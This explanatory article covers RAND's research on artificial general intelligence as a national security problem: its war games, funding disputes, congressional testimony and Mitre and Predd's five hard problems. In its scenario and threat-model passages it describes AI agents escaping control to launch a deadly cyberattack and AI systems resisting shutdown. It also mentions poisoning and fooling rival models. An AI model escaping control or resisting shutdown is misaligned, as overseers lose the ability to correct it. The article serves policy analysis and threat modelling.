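# RAND's treatment of artificial general intelligence as a national security problem

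## RAND and its research on AGI

RAND is an American nonprofit research organization that advises governments on public policy. It is best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Since December 2023 it has run a research programme on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level or better ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Its researchers study how the arrival of AGI, or even the expectation of it, would affect US security, and how the US government should respond. The programme's best-known product is a February 2025 paper in which RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd name five "hard" national security problems.

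The organization began in 1946 as Project RAND, backed by the US Army Air Forces, and became independent in 1948. The name is a contraction of "research and development". RAND says its money comes from federal, state and local governments and from philanthropy. It operates four federally funded research and development centers, independent bodies that do studies for the government. Three work for the Defense Department and one for the Department of Homeland Security. In 2023 RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue.

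### A Cold War inheritance

RAND's researchers analyze AGI using terms their predecessors developed for nuclear weapons. The central term is deterrence, which means persuading an adversary not to attack by making an attack look worse than holding back. A state can harden or hide potential targets so that an attack looks likely to fail (deterrence by denial), or it can threaten to retaliate (deterrence by punishment). *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI. One of its contributors, the political scientist Karl Mueller, adds positive inducements, such as agreements to share technology, that make peace the better option.

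Strategic stability is a condition in which deterrence works well on all sides, so rival states have little incentive to attack first or to escalate in a crisis. It depends on whether either side loses by waiting. If two nuclear powers could each absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other, neither gains by going first, and both have time to think in a crisis. If one side's missiles are vulnerable, even if the number of warheads is the same as before, the other side can hope to win by striking first. The vulnerable side knows this, so it has a reason to fire before it loses the chance.

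In the AGI debate, first-mover advantage gives states a reason to attack, as vulnerable missiles do in the nuclear case. The term means the lasting benefit a state gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. If leaders think that whoever gets to AGI first will stay ahead, each has a reason to hurry and to stop the other, either by sabotage or by a preventive attack, which aims to keep a rival from gaining a future capability. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a mistaken belief that a rival is close to a decisive capability could also set off an attack.

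In the 1950s, RAND researchers also developed the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of a race that nobody wants. In this thought experiment, the police hold two partners in crime, and each must choose between betraying the other and staying silent. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other chooses, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both betrayed. RAND's 2025 newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies the model to competition for AGI.

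Ideas from nuclear strategy fit AGI imperfectly. Nuclear weapons need large installations that other states can see and count, and they have few civilian uses. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two of the essayists in the 2025 collection, point out that civilian and military AI are deeply entangled and often do the same job, so checking what a rival is building would mean prying into its economic and military secrets. Private companies also build much of the technology, a complication early nuclear strategists did not face.

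RAND's work on AGI inherits some of its methods and temperament from the Cold War. In the ChinaTalk interview *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, recalled asking the strategist Andrew Marshall which of RAND's methods had mattered most. Matheny suggested deterrence theory, game theory and simulation, but Marshall chose war games because they made decisionmakers notice their unrealistic assumptions. Matheny also said that some Cold War staff turned down a pension because they expected to die in a nuclear war before they could draw it, and that colleagues working on AI policy now feel a similar urgency.

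### The initiative and its premise

Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022. He had previously directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds technology for US intelligence agencies. He had also founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and led White House policy on technology and national security under President Biden.

Mitre is a lawyer by training who spent more than a decade in senior posts at the Defense Department and was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. In January 2026 RAND made Mitre its chief research officer, in charge of all its US-based research (RAND, 2026). Predd, an electrical engineer who has worked at RAND since 2006, directs the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. RAND launched the Center's predecessor, the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, in December 2023, and it had become a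 center by October 2025.

In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd focus the initiative on the single question of how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. They concede that the timelines, technical routes and consequences are uncertain, but start from the premise that AI which matches or exceeds human ability is "a technically credible possibility". Assuming otherwise, they argue, runs an unacceptable risk of leaving the country "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives".

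This argument rests on the consequences of being wrong, so it does not require a forecast. Officials who plan for AGI that never comes will have wasted some analysis, while officials who do not plan will have to improvise if it does come. The argument is strong for contingency plans, which require few resources. It is much weaker for large or dangerous commitments, such as racing a rival or rebuilding a country's infrastructure, because acting on a false alarm would then do serious damage, and the decision has to take into account how likely AGI is. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) mostly limits itself to contingency planning. It argues that leaders, whether bullish or bearish about AI, should be ready to adapt their plans to events that could arrive this decade.

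Definitions of AGI vary even within the programme. Mitre and Predd describe AGI as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) count a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They find it plausible that AGI, under this definition, could emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier.

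As of December 2026, the premise is easier to accept than it was at the launch. The strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved famous mathematical conjectures and do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Their ability is still uneven across tasks, so whether they count as AGI depends a lot on the range of tasks that "wide variety" is taken to mean.

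### The Day After AGI exercises

If nobody knows when or in what form AGI will come, there is little direct evidence about how a government would handle it. The programme therefore uses games to study the question. A Day After AGI exercise usually simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council, in which participants advise the president on an AI crisis. The format comes from an older RAND method, also called the Day After.

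*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how a session runs. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours, with no preparation. Each takes an official's role and speaks for that office's interests, but need not imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present one, and takes questions. The players then work out what the crisis means for US security, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend what the president should do.

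In a second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players respond again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to look back at their first answers. Some groups also "backcast", asking what someone could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, players first face a cyberattack of unknown origin that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One game week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers another scenario, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company says it has already reached AGI and wants help from the US government.

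Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts then search the notes for the judgments that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the "playbooks", or ready-made response plans, that they found missing.

The programme has grown quickly. Girven, a member of the exercise team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 players a session. RAND now puts the total in the hundreds. The published reports rest on smaller sets:

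- Robot Insurgency draws on four runs.
- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, had ten runs with 119 participants, on a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.
- Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, had 26 games on economic disruption.

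Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) also used this method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the exercises, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, the officials played cabinet members dealing with criminals' misuse of a government-backed AI model.

Smith and colleagues defend gaming as a way to explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they connect, which seems right. A game can show which facts people look for first, where agencies would interfere with each other, and which plans are missing because everyone assumed someone else had written them. Running a short game many times with different people reveals more of this than running one long game would.

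A game cannot show how likely a crisis is or whether a remedy would work. Robot Insurgency starts from the premise that AI agents have escaped control, so the players' alarm is not evidence that AI agents will do so. When players ask for a new capability, they show demand for it, but engineers would still have to find out whether they can build it.

The mix of players also matters. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former government principals or staff. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, who may reason quite differently from a cabinet secretary. The team also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. Smith and colleagues are deferring judgment about the best policies until they have enough runs to compare. Girven likewise says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

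### How much weight each publication carries

The reports on these games belong to RAND's research report series, the most heavily reviewed format for its AGI work. RAND states on its page for Smith and colleagues' report that all its research reports undergo "rigorous peer review". Smith and colleagues thank two reviewers, both from RAND, so the review was not the anonymous outside kind that academic journals use.

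Expert Insights papers are less formal. RAND describes the series as "perspectives on timely policy issues" on the web page for *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The page doesn't mention peer review, though RAND says elsewhere that all its research publications go through quality assurance. The five-problems paper is also in this series, so it is better described as a considered argument by two senior researchers than as a RAND finding.

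Commissioned essays represent RAND less directly. RAND published the 2025 collection on the AGI race as an Expert Insights volume, jointly with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. The editors checked spelling, edited lightly for consistency and otherwise printed the essays "as submitted". They did not ask the contributors to use a common definition of AGI or of stability. In the collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could be safer because it would shorten the period in which states misjudge each other, while Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger.

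Testimony is the record of what RAND staff tell legislators and other official bodies. It can carry political weight, but the views in it are the witness's own. Even Matheny, who heads RAND, described the opinions in his April 2023 statement to a Senate committee as "the author's alone" in a footnote. The lightest format is the initiative's Substack newsletter, which Mitre and Predd introduced as an experiment in sharing "insights, hypotheses, and ideas" and as a complement to the longer research.

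RAND does not take an institutional position on AGI in any of these formats. It says that it does not advocate for specific policies, and its authors contradict one another in print, so the claims in these publications are their own rather than RAND's.

### Funders and critics

Clients, often government agencies, commission most RAND research, but RAND started its AGI work itself and pays for it from operating income and gifts. In 2025 the AGI initiative listed these philanthropic donors and advisers to donors: Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, DALHAP Investments, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse and Ergo Impact. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who are also the main funders of Open Philanthropy. A more recent RAND list, covering the whole division that houses the Center, includes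 Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Audacious Project. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations.

That assurance was tested publicly in December 2023, the month the initiative launched. Politico reported that RAND staff had helped write President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and it drew attention to RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy. A 2024 letter to Matheny from the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee restates the report's main points. According to Politico, RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which required developers of powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI.

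RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and described RAND's job as researching critical topics and then sharing that research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that, also in December 2023, the House science committee raised concern about the influence of research from groups like RAND on the federal standards agency that the order had put to work on AI testing.

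Both sides therefore agree that RAND contributed to the order but differ over how much. According to the Senate letter, the order contains all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress the month before. This is consistent with RAND having influenced the order, but also with RAND having recommended what the White House already had in mind. The letter is partisan and contains some errors. It calls Open Philanthropy, a separate grantmaker, the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, and it lists Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic, a post he had left in December 2023.

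Neither the letter nor Politico's reporting, as the letter relays it, identifies a finding that a donor changed. There is stronger evidence that donors influence which subjects RAND studies. Speaking of RAND's sponsors, Matheny told ChinaTalk, "they own the question. We own the results." RAND says it uses philanthropic money for projects too new or too urgent to attract its usual clients. Several of these donors have worried about AI catastrophe for years, and their gifts help explain why RAND has a center for AGI.

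## RAND's testimony to Congress, 2023 to 2025

Between February and June 2023, before RAND's AGI programme existed, Matheny took his concerns about AI to four congressional committees. In his written statements he discussed AI in general and never mentioned AGI, but he asked for specific rules on chips, companies and models. In March 2025, Mitre presented the five hard problems to a Senate subcommittee. He spoke about far more powerful systems than Matheny had, and mostly asked the government to prepare for them.

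### Matheny's first three statements

Matheny asked for more attention to synthetic biology and AI in *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, delivered on 28 February 2023. Synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, might enable a state, a group or even one person to build viruses that kill many millions of people, on purpose or by accident. Attackers could use AI to create new cyber weapons and spread disinformation on an unprecedented scale.

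Matheny gave four reasons why intelligence agencies would struggle with these threats. Companies drive much of the work, and the agencies often do not watch them. The technologies move faster than government policy. Most of the people who can assess the technologies work in industry and have rarely dealt with national security. A dangerous project can also look just like a harmless one from the outside. He repeated these reasons almost word for word at the next two hearings.

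His six recommendations were all for the intelligence agencies. For example, he wanted them to give security clearances to hundreds of leading scientists and engineers who could then advise the government. He also wanted a way to share secret findings about technology with the other members of the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and with France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea.

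Eight days later, Matheny testified to the Senate Homeland Security committee about AI alone. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), he said that AI could help people design advanced biological weapons, among other things, and that the US might be unable to tell for certain who had misused the technology. He suggested that the government consider regulating AI, after weighing the effects on security, civil liberties and competitiveness. He was firmer about the AI that federal agencies buy or build, for which he wanted safety requirements and techniques such as watermarks that identify machine-written text.

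Matheny (2023) made the most detailed proposals in *Artificial Intelligence*, his 19 April testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee on what the Defense Department could do. He proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report their largest AI projects. His example thresholds were more than 1,000 AI chips in a computing cluster, 10^27 bit operations in a training run, or 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) in a finished model. He would allow chip exports for harmless uses if someone could slow the chips down remotely. He also wanted research on built-in chip controls that would stop anyone from developing a large model without security safeguards.

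Matheny's recommendations serve three purposes, though he did not group them this way. Some protect or extend the US lead (advantage). Some constrain developers, including American ones, to make AI safer (caution). Others help the government anticipate or withstand threats (preparation).

| Recommendation | Hearing | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Give AI and synthetic biology higher priority in intelligence work | February | Preparation |
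| Produce national intelligence assessments of both, including the risk of misuse | February | Preparation |
| Share classified technology intelligence with allies | February | Advantage |
| Publicize authoritarian states' violations of technology norms and treaties | February | Advantage |
| Collect more intelligence on foreign developers | All three | Preparation |
| Bring private-sector experts into government work | All three | Preparation |
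| Keep cyber strategies and test attacks up to date with AI | March, April | Preparation |
| Spend more on biosecurity and biodefense | March | Preparation |
| Promote international standards for privacy, security and safety | March | Caution and advantage |
| Consider a regulatory framework | March | Caution |
| Treat AI computing hardware as critical infrastructure and consider tracking it | March | Caution and advantage |
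| Put safety and security requirements into federal AI purchases and development | March | Caution |
| Keep strong export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | April | Advantage |
| Require reports on large clusters, training runs and models | April | Caution |
| Make cloud providers and AI developers check who their customers are | April | Caution and advantage |
| Require AI developers to protect their models from theft | April | Advantage |
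| Research security controls inside AI chips | April | Caution and advantage |
| Research ways to test AI systems before release | April | Caution |

When answering questions in April, Matheny went further than he had in writing. Senator Joe Manchin asked what Congress should do differently from the early days of the internet, when it regulated too late. Matheny called for a licensing regime, according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023). He wanted the government to be able to forbid companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, and to require security guarantees before release. The other two witnesses, executives at the defense technology companies Palantir and Shift5, also accepted that AI needed regulation.

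### Stolen models and the case for a pause

Senator Mike Rounds asked the April witnesses about an open letter in which AI experts and industry leaders had just called for a pause in AI development. Rounds thought the greater risk was pausing while rivals moved ahead. Matheny objected that an international agreement to pause would be "close to impossible" to verify, and that it was unclear what anyone would do with the time. He preferred that democracies stay in the lead and set the safety rules.

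Later, when a senator asked what kept the witnesses up at night, Matheny described AI that helps people develop cyber weapons and bioweapons for which there are no reliable defenses. He thought the models involved would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology, chips or chipmaking equipment. He said the "strongest argument for a pause" was that American labs needed time to improve their cybersecurity so that adversaries would be less likely to steal their models.

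A pause for this purpose avoids both of Matheny's earlier objections. It does not need China's agreement, because the aim is to keep China from taking what American labs build. It also has a clear use and would end once the labs were secure. Matheny called this the strongest argument for a pause but never said that he favored one. His video overview, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which RAND edited from the hearing, includes that remark but omits his doubts. Viewers could easily think he was more supportive of a pause than he was.

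His worry also weakens the case for racing, which assumes that each advance extends a country's lead over its rivals. If a rival can steal the finished model, the advance helps both countries, though only one paid for it, and dangerous capabilities reach everyone sooner. Securing the labs would then strengthen the US position more than speeding them up would.

This holds only while rivals depend on American work. If China can build equally dangerous models by itself, an American delay does not prevent them, and the US may lose its lead. Josh Lospinoso of Shift5 told the same hearing that guarding models protects them only for a time, because the knowledge behind them eventually gets out through academic papers. Chips need a different remedy from stolen models, since export controls can slow a rival without slowing American labs. Taken as a whole, Matheny's worry supports denying rivals the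 hardware and building models no faster than the labs can protect them.

Matheny was also willing to slow rivals by more aggressive means. Asked about priorities for federal investment, he named four: letting foreign scientists and engineers stay in the US, cybersecurity requirements for the leading labs, export controls, and research that companies neglect. He included in that research both safety and "how we break other countries' models". He mentioned corrupting a model's training data, feeding a model inputs designed to fool it, and model inversion, which extracts information about the training data from a model's responses. Such attacks could preserve a US lead without the US speeding up its own development. They could also give rivals a reason to attack American models in return. Matheny did not discuss that danger, though he said others were already using these techniques against the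 US.

### A fourth statement, and who testified afterwards

Matheny testified on AI once more in 2023, on 22 June, before the House science committee. Its chairman, Frank Lucas, opened the hearing by asking for safeguards "without overregulation", according to the committee's official record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Matheny (2023) argued in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that caution would help the US compete. He said government safety standards had helped the early American aviation, car and drug industries win customers' trust and lead their markets. A major AI accident could destroy the American lead, just as nuclear accidents had turned people against nuclear power. The argument works best when buyers bear the risk, as airline passengers do. It is weaker for a model that helps a stranger make a weapon, because the victims are not the customers and cannot punish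 the company by buying elsewhere.

His five recommendations leaned more toward caution than the April list:

- Fund ambitious research on testing AI systems, on safety controls in chips, and on agents that keep to a set of values in every situation.
- Offer prizes for progress on safety and security.
- Assess risks before training a model, and test it for safety before release.
- Give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, enough resources for its AI work.
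- Require reports on large AI projects, customer checks and protection against theft.

Export controls were not on this list, perhaps because the committee deals with research and standards. The reporting threshold for training runs also changed, from 10^27 bit operations to 10^26 operations. This may be little more than a change of unit, even though the new number is ten times smaller. If an operation on a 16-bit number counts as 16 bit operations, the old threshold equals about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is close to the new one.

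RAND (2026) lists 20 testimonies and written submissions between June 2024 and January 2026. Only one is about AGI, and Mitre gave that testimony in 2025. None is by Matheny, RAND's president.

Jeff Alstott, the founding director of RAND's center for technology and security policy, does not appear in the list either. He spoke alongside Mitre and Predd at a Harvard event in May 2025. The Berkman Klein Center's page for the event, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, links to a summary of testimony he gave but gives no date for it. He probably testified before June 2024, and there is no good evidence that he testified in 2025.

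### Mitre's testimony on AGI

Mitre testified on 25 March 2025 before the cybersecurity subcommittee that had heard Matheny in April 2023. Rounds now chaired it, and he and Jacky Rosen were the only senators present. The hearing was about how the military could use AI in cyberspace. The other two witnesses came from Scale AI and Cohere, companies that sell AI to governments, and both asked for faster adoption and easier procurement.

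Early in his testimony, Mitre asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could instantly do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent in the field. He argued that this could upset the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace, but did not say which side would gain. In his example, the government learns of the breakthrough from the announcement, when it may be too late to plan.

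He then went through the five problems. In the written statement, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, he proposed them as a test for the National Defense Strategy that the Pentagon was about to write. The statement contains no other recommendations. Mitre gave his three main ones when Rounds, who began from the premise that "we can't slow down", asked how to keep developing AI without losing sight of the dangers. The transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025) has them as follows:

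- **Understand the technology.** Private companies are developing it, so national security officials need to follow its progress closely enough to avoid being shocked.
- **Look for military uses.** The government should give its operators the computing power and networks to experiment with AI, and look for possible routes to a wonder weapon.
- **Prepare for contingencies.** The government should have plans ready in case, for example, humans lose control of an AI system or China unexpectedly gets ahead.

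Two of these recommendations are about preparation and the third is about advantage. None would constrain AI developers. Rosen pressed him on this, asking how to design guardrails that reduce risk without stifling innovation. Mitre replied that benchmarks, or standard tests, were crucial for finding out whether a model could carry out cyberattacks or help a nonexpert design a bioweapon. He left it to the government to decide what to do about such risks, including whether to regulate.

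Later questions covered energy, procurement, the workforce and human control of weapons. On weapons, Mitre suggested asking whether a system needs a kill switch, and whether operators could cut off a model that had escaped its limits. He thought the Pentagon paid too little attention to what AI might be able to do in two to five years. Rounds asked whether the department and industry had a regular way to exchange ideas, and Mitre said such contacts were ad hoc. He cited the surprise over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, as something better contacts might help avoid.

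His advice does not fit easily with the problems he listed. He warned that a wonder weapon could speed up the race and that the race could lead to war, yet he advised the military to look for routes to a wonder weapon and proposed nothing to slow the race. One could argue that the US must know what is possible in order to guard against it, but a rival watching American experiments would find it hard to tell whether they were for defense.

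### What changed, and what became policy

The threats RAND's witnesses described grew between 2023 and 2025, while the measures they asked for became milder. Mitre did not mention disinformation, which was prominent in Matheny's early statements. He added loss of control and war brought on by an AI race, although Matheny had touched on loss of control in June 2023 when he called for research on agents that keep to their values. Matheny had asked for licences, reporting rules and limits on sharing models, whereas Mitre asked for knowledge, experiments and plans. Mitre mentioned export controls and AI security, but as areas that already received a lot of attention.

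It is hard to say why the advice changed, because several other things had changed too. The witness was different, the hearing was about using AI rather than regulating it, and there was a new administration, which, as Rosen pointed out, was concerned that guardrails could inhibit innovation. Mitre's restraint on regulation also fits the programme's focus on being ready for AGI whatever the rules are.

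President Biden adopted the reporting rule in an October 2023 executive order. The order based the rule on the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had proposed, and set the threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations, the figure in Matheny's June statement. RAND's part in drafting the order is disputed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, two months before Mitre testified.

Measures that place few limits on American developers have fared better. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration backed testing advanced models for national security risks, wider military use of AI, stronger biosecurity and better checks on where exported chips end up. These match several of Matheny's and Mitre's recommendations, but many others had proposed them too, so this does not show that RAND persuaded anyone. The administration has resisted broader rules. Democrats at a House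 hearing in January 2026 attacked its campaign against AI regulation in US states and abroad, Lima-Strong (2026) reported in *Transcript*.

The US introduced export controls on chips in October 2022, before Matheny testified, and he wanted to keep them strong. In December 2025, however, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. The next month, a witness told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the American advantage in computing was large and growing, and that Chinese leaders were struggling to deal with it. The testimony, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), was responding to the argument that China was catching up so quickly in making its own chips that the US might as well sell it American ones. If the witness is right, Matheny's 2023 concern about chips still applies, and looser controls would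 help a rival that cannot yet supply itself.

Theft remains a problem too. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee, where Matheny had begun his testimony in 2023, that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). *China willing to 'buy' or 'steal' US tech to get ahead* (Quaggin) describes another hearing where witnesses and lawmakers made similar accusations against China. They also warned that American immigration policy could be holding back innovation, which suggests that Matheny's advice on foreign talent has not been followed either.

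Congress was still working on a major AI bill more than three years after Matheny suggested a regulatory framework. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September. He also wanted to add provisions on containing AI models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

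## The list of five national security problems

Mitre drew his Senate testimony from a paper of the same title that he and Predd had published a month earlier, in February 2025. As in their other work, they treat AGI as plausible but its pace and aftermath as uncertain, so the government can't plan only for the most likely future. They propose judging any strategy against five problems at once.

### What the five problems are

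A wonder weapon is a capability that emerges suddenly and gives its owner a decisive military advantage. In his testimony, Mitre gave the example of an AI that finds and exploits holes in an enemy's cyberdefenses so well that its owner could launch a splendid first strike, an attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate. In a June 2025 talk, he added a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out. He said no such tools existed at the time.

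A shift in national power is broader and usually slower. It happens as countries adopt AGI throughout their armed forces and other sources of power, and those that adopt it well gain influence over those that don't. Mitre thinks the history of military innovation shows that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it.

The next problem is that AI could help nonexperts build weapons of mass destruction by acting as what Mitre calls a "malicious mentor", explaining each step. He includes virulent malware among the dangerous weapons, and accepts that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it.

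Mitre and Predd's fourth problem, "artificial entities with agency", concerns AI systems that act outside human control. A system with advanced programming skills might escape the computers it was meant to stay on and act across the internet in ways its designers did not intend. In the extreme case, called loss of control, the system resists being turned off because shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal.

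Instability is the danger that comes from the race itself, in which countries afraid of falling behind may build up arms or strike first.

| Problem | Who acts | Who is harmed | Must AGI already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One state, suddenly | Its military rivals | Yes, or something close to it |
| Shifts in national power | Many states, over time | States that adopt AGI late or badly | Yes, in wide use |
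| Nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction | Individuals and small groups | Anyone the weapon reaches | No, a narrower system may be enough |
| AI systems beyond human control | The AI system | Its operators and anyone else in its way | No, autonomy matters more than breadth |
| Instability | States and companies in the race | Potentially everyone | No, the belief that it is coming is enough |

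The same technology can pose several of the five problems. For example, a state could use an AI that is extremely good at breaking into computers as a wonder weapon, a lone criminal could learn from it, the AI could hack for its own purposes, and a rumor that it exists could start a crisis. The problems differ mainly in whose behavior the government would have to change. Threatening retaliation may deter another state but is unlikely to deter an anonymous attacker, and nobody knows whether it would deter an AI system.

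### Why a remedy for one problem can worsen another

Mitre and Predd's central claim is that progress on one of these problems may undermine progress on others. Wonder weapons and shifts in power give a country reasons to build and adopt AI quickly, but haste makes it more likely that developers lose control of a system or that a frightened rival attacks. Sharing AI widely would keep any one country from monopolizing it, but would also make it available to people who want to build weapons.

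They therefore warn against designing a strategy for a single scenario. A government that expects a wonder weapon within two years might put everything into building it first. If AGI instead spreads gradually through many companies and countries, that government will have alarmed its rivals and neglected adoption, which would have mattered more. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) similarly recommends that the US balance its near-term and long-term bets on AI.

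Three well-known proposals make a useful test of the claim:

- **A crash government project to build AGI.** In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts.
- **Tight export controls.** The US would stop China from buying advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.
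- **Open release of model weights.** If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it.

In the table below, "helps" means the proposal would reduce the problem for the United States. Scores labelled "RAND" are based on statements by RAND authors or witnesses about the proposal or a very similar one. The other scores are inferences from the definitions above.

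| Proposal | Wonder weapons | National power | Nonexperts | Loss of control | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash government project | Helps (RAND) | Mixed (RAND) | Helps (inference) | Worsens (RAND) | Worsens (RAND) |
| Tight export controls | Helps (inference) | Helps (inference) | Little effect (inference) | Mixed (inference) | Worsens (inference) |
| Open release of weights | Mixed (inference) | Worsens (RAND) | Worsens (RAND) | Mixed (inference) | Helps (inference) |

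If a US crash project worked, the US would get the most powerful capabilities first. In a mathematical model of the race published by RAND, this is the main benefit of going faster, and the risks include uncontrolled AGI and conflict between great powers. In the Two Moonshots scenario of RAND's *Infinite Potential* games, China announces its own crash programme. Players often wanted to invest in American labs and relax energy regulations for them, and they also discussed giving the labs access to sensitive or even classified data. In the games, options that helped American developers could also make relations with China less stable. Kreps, however, thinks a faster race could be safer.

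The effect on national power is less clear. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter summary of eight imagined futures, suggests that centralized development of AGI might strengthen the US. But adoption may matter more than invention, and a secret project would keep its best models from most of the businesses and agencies that could use them. It would also keep them from would-be terrorists, which is why the project is scored "helps" under nonexperts. That score assumes the project replaces commercial development. If it only speeds up other developers, misuse becomes more likely, and RAND's race model counts misuse among the downsides of acceleration.

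Export controls on advanced chips would slow China's training of rival models and leave it with less computing power for using AI. They would do little to prevent misuse by nonexperts, who need only access to a finished model, not a data center. A longer lead would give American labs more time for safety work, though nothing obliges them to use it that way. The controls could worsen instability because a country that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to act while it still can. They may also damage cooperation that both countries need. In *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025), Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND go through the five problems and argue that neither country can manage misuse or runaway AI agents alone.

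**Open release.** In "Cold War 2", one of RAND's eight futures, decentralized AGI development strengthens US rivals, especially China. Publishing weights is only one way to decentralize AI, so that label fits open release only loosely. Open release fits better under the nonexperts problem, given the limits on sharing powerful models that Matheny sought in 2023. A developer cannot recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards. The government would then have to rely on measures such as monitoring who has acquired dangerous capabilities and detecting outbreaks early. Players in the pandemic games run by Shenk and colleagues asked for both.

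Open release does have advantages. No state could get a decisive lead from a model that every other state also has, although each could use it as a starting point for something more dangerous. Outside researchers could look for flaws the developer missed, but nobody could shut down every copy if the model turned out to be uncontrollable. Open release should also reduce one motive for preventive attacks, because bombing a data center would do little to keep a rival from getting a model that everyone has already downloaded.

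Each proposal helps with at least one problem and worsens another, which supports Mitre and Predd's modest claim that remedies may conflict. Some remedies barely do, however. Protecting model weights from theft, for example, would preserve a lead, keep dangerous models from spreading and make it harder for a careless group to run one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights. The government could give that help without starting a crash project. Tighter secrecy could make rivals more suspicious of what a lab is doing, but that harm seems small compared with the gains on so many of the other problems.

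The conflicts are worst when a proposal changes how fast AI advances or how many people have it. A government that used the list well would therefore start with measures that change neither, such as security.

### Whether AGI is too vague to plan around

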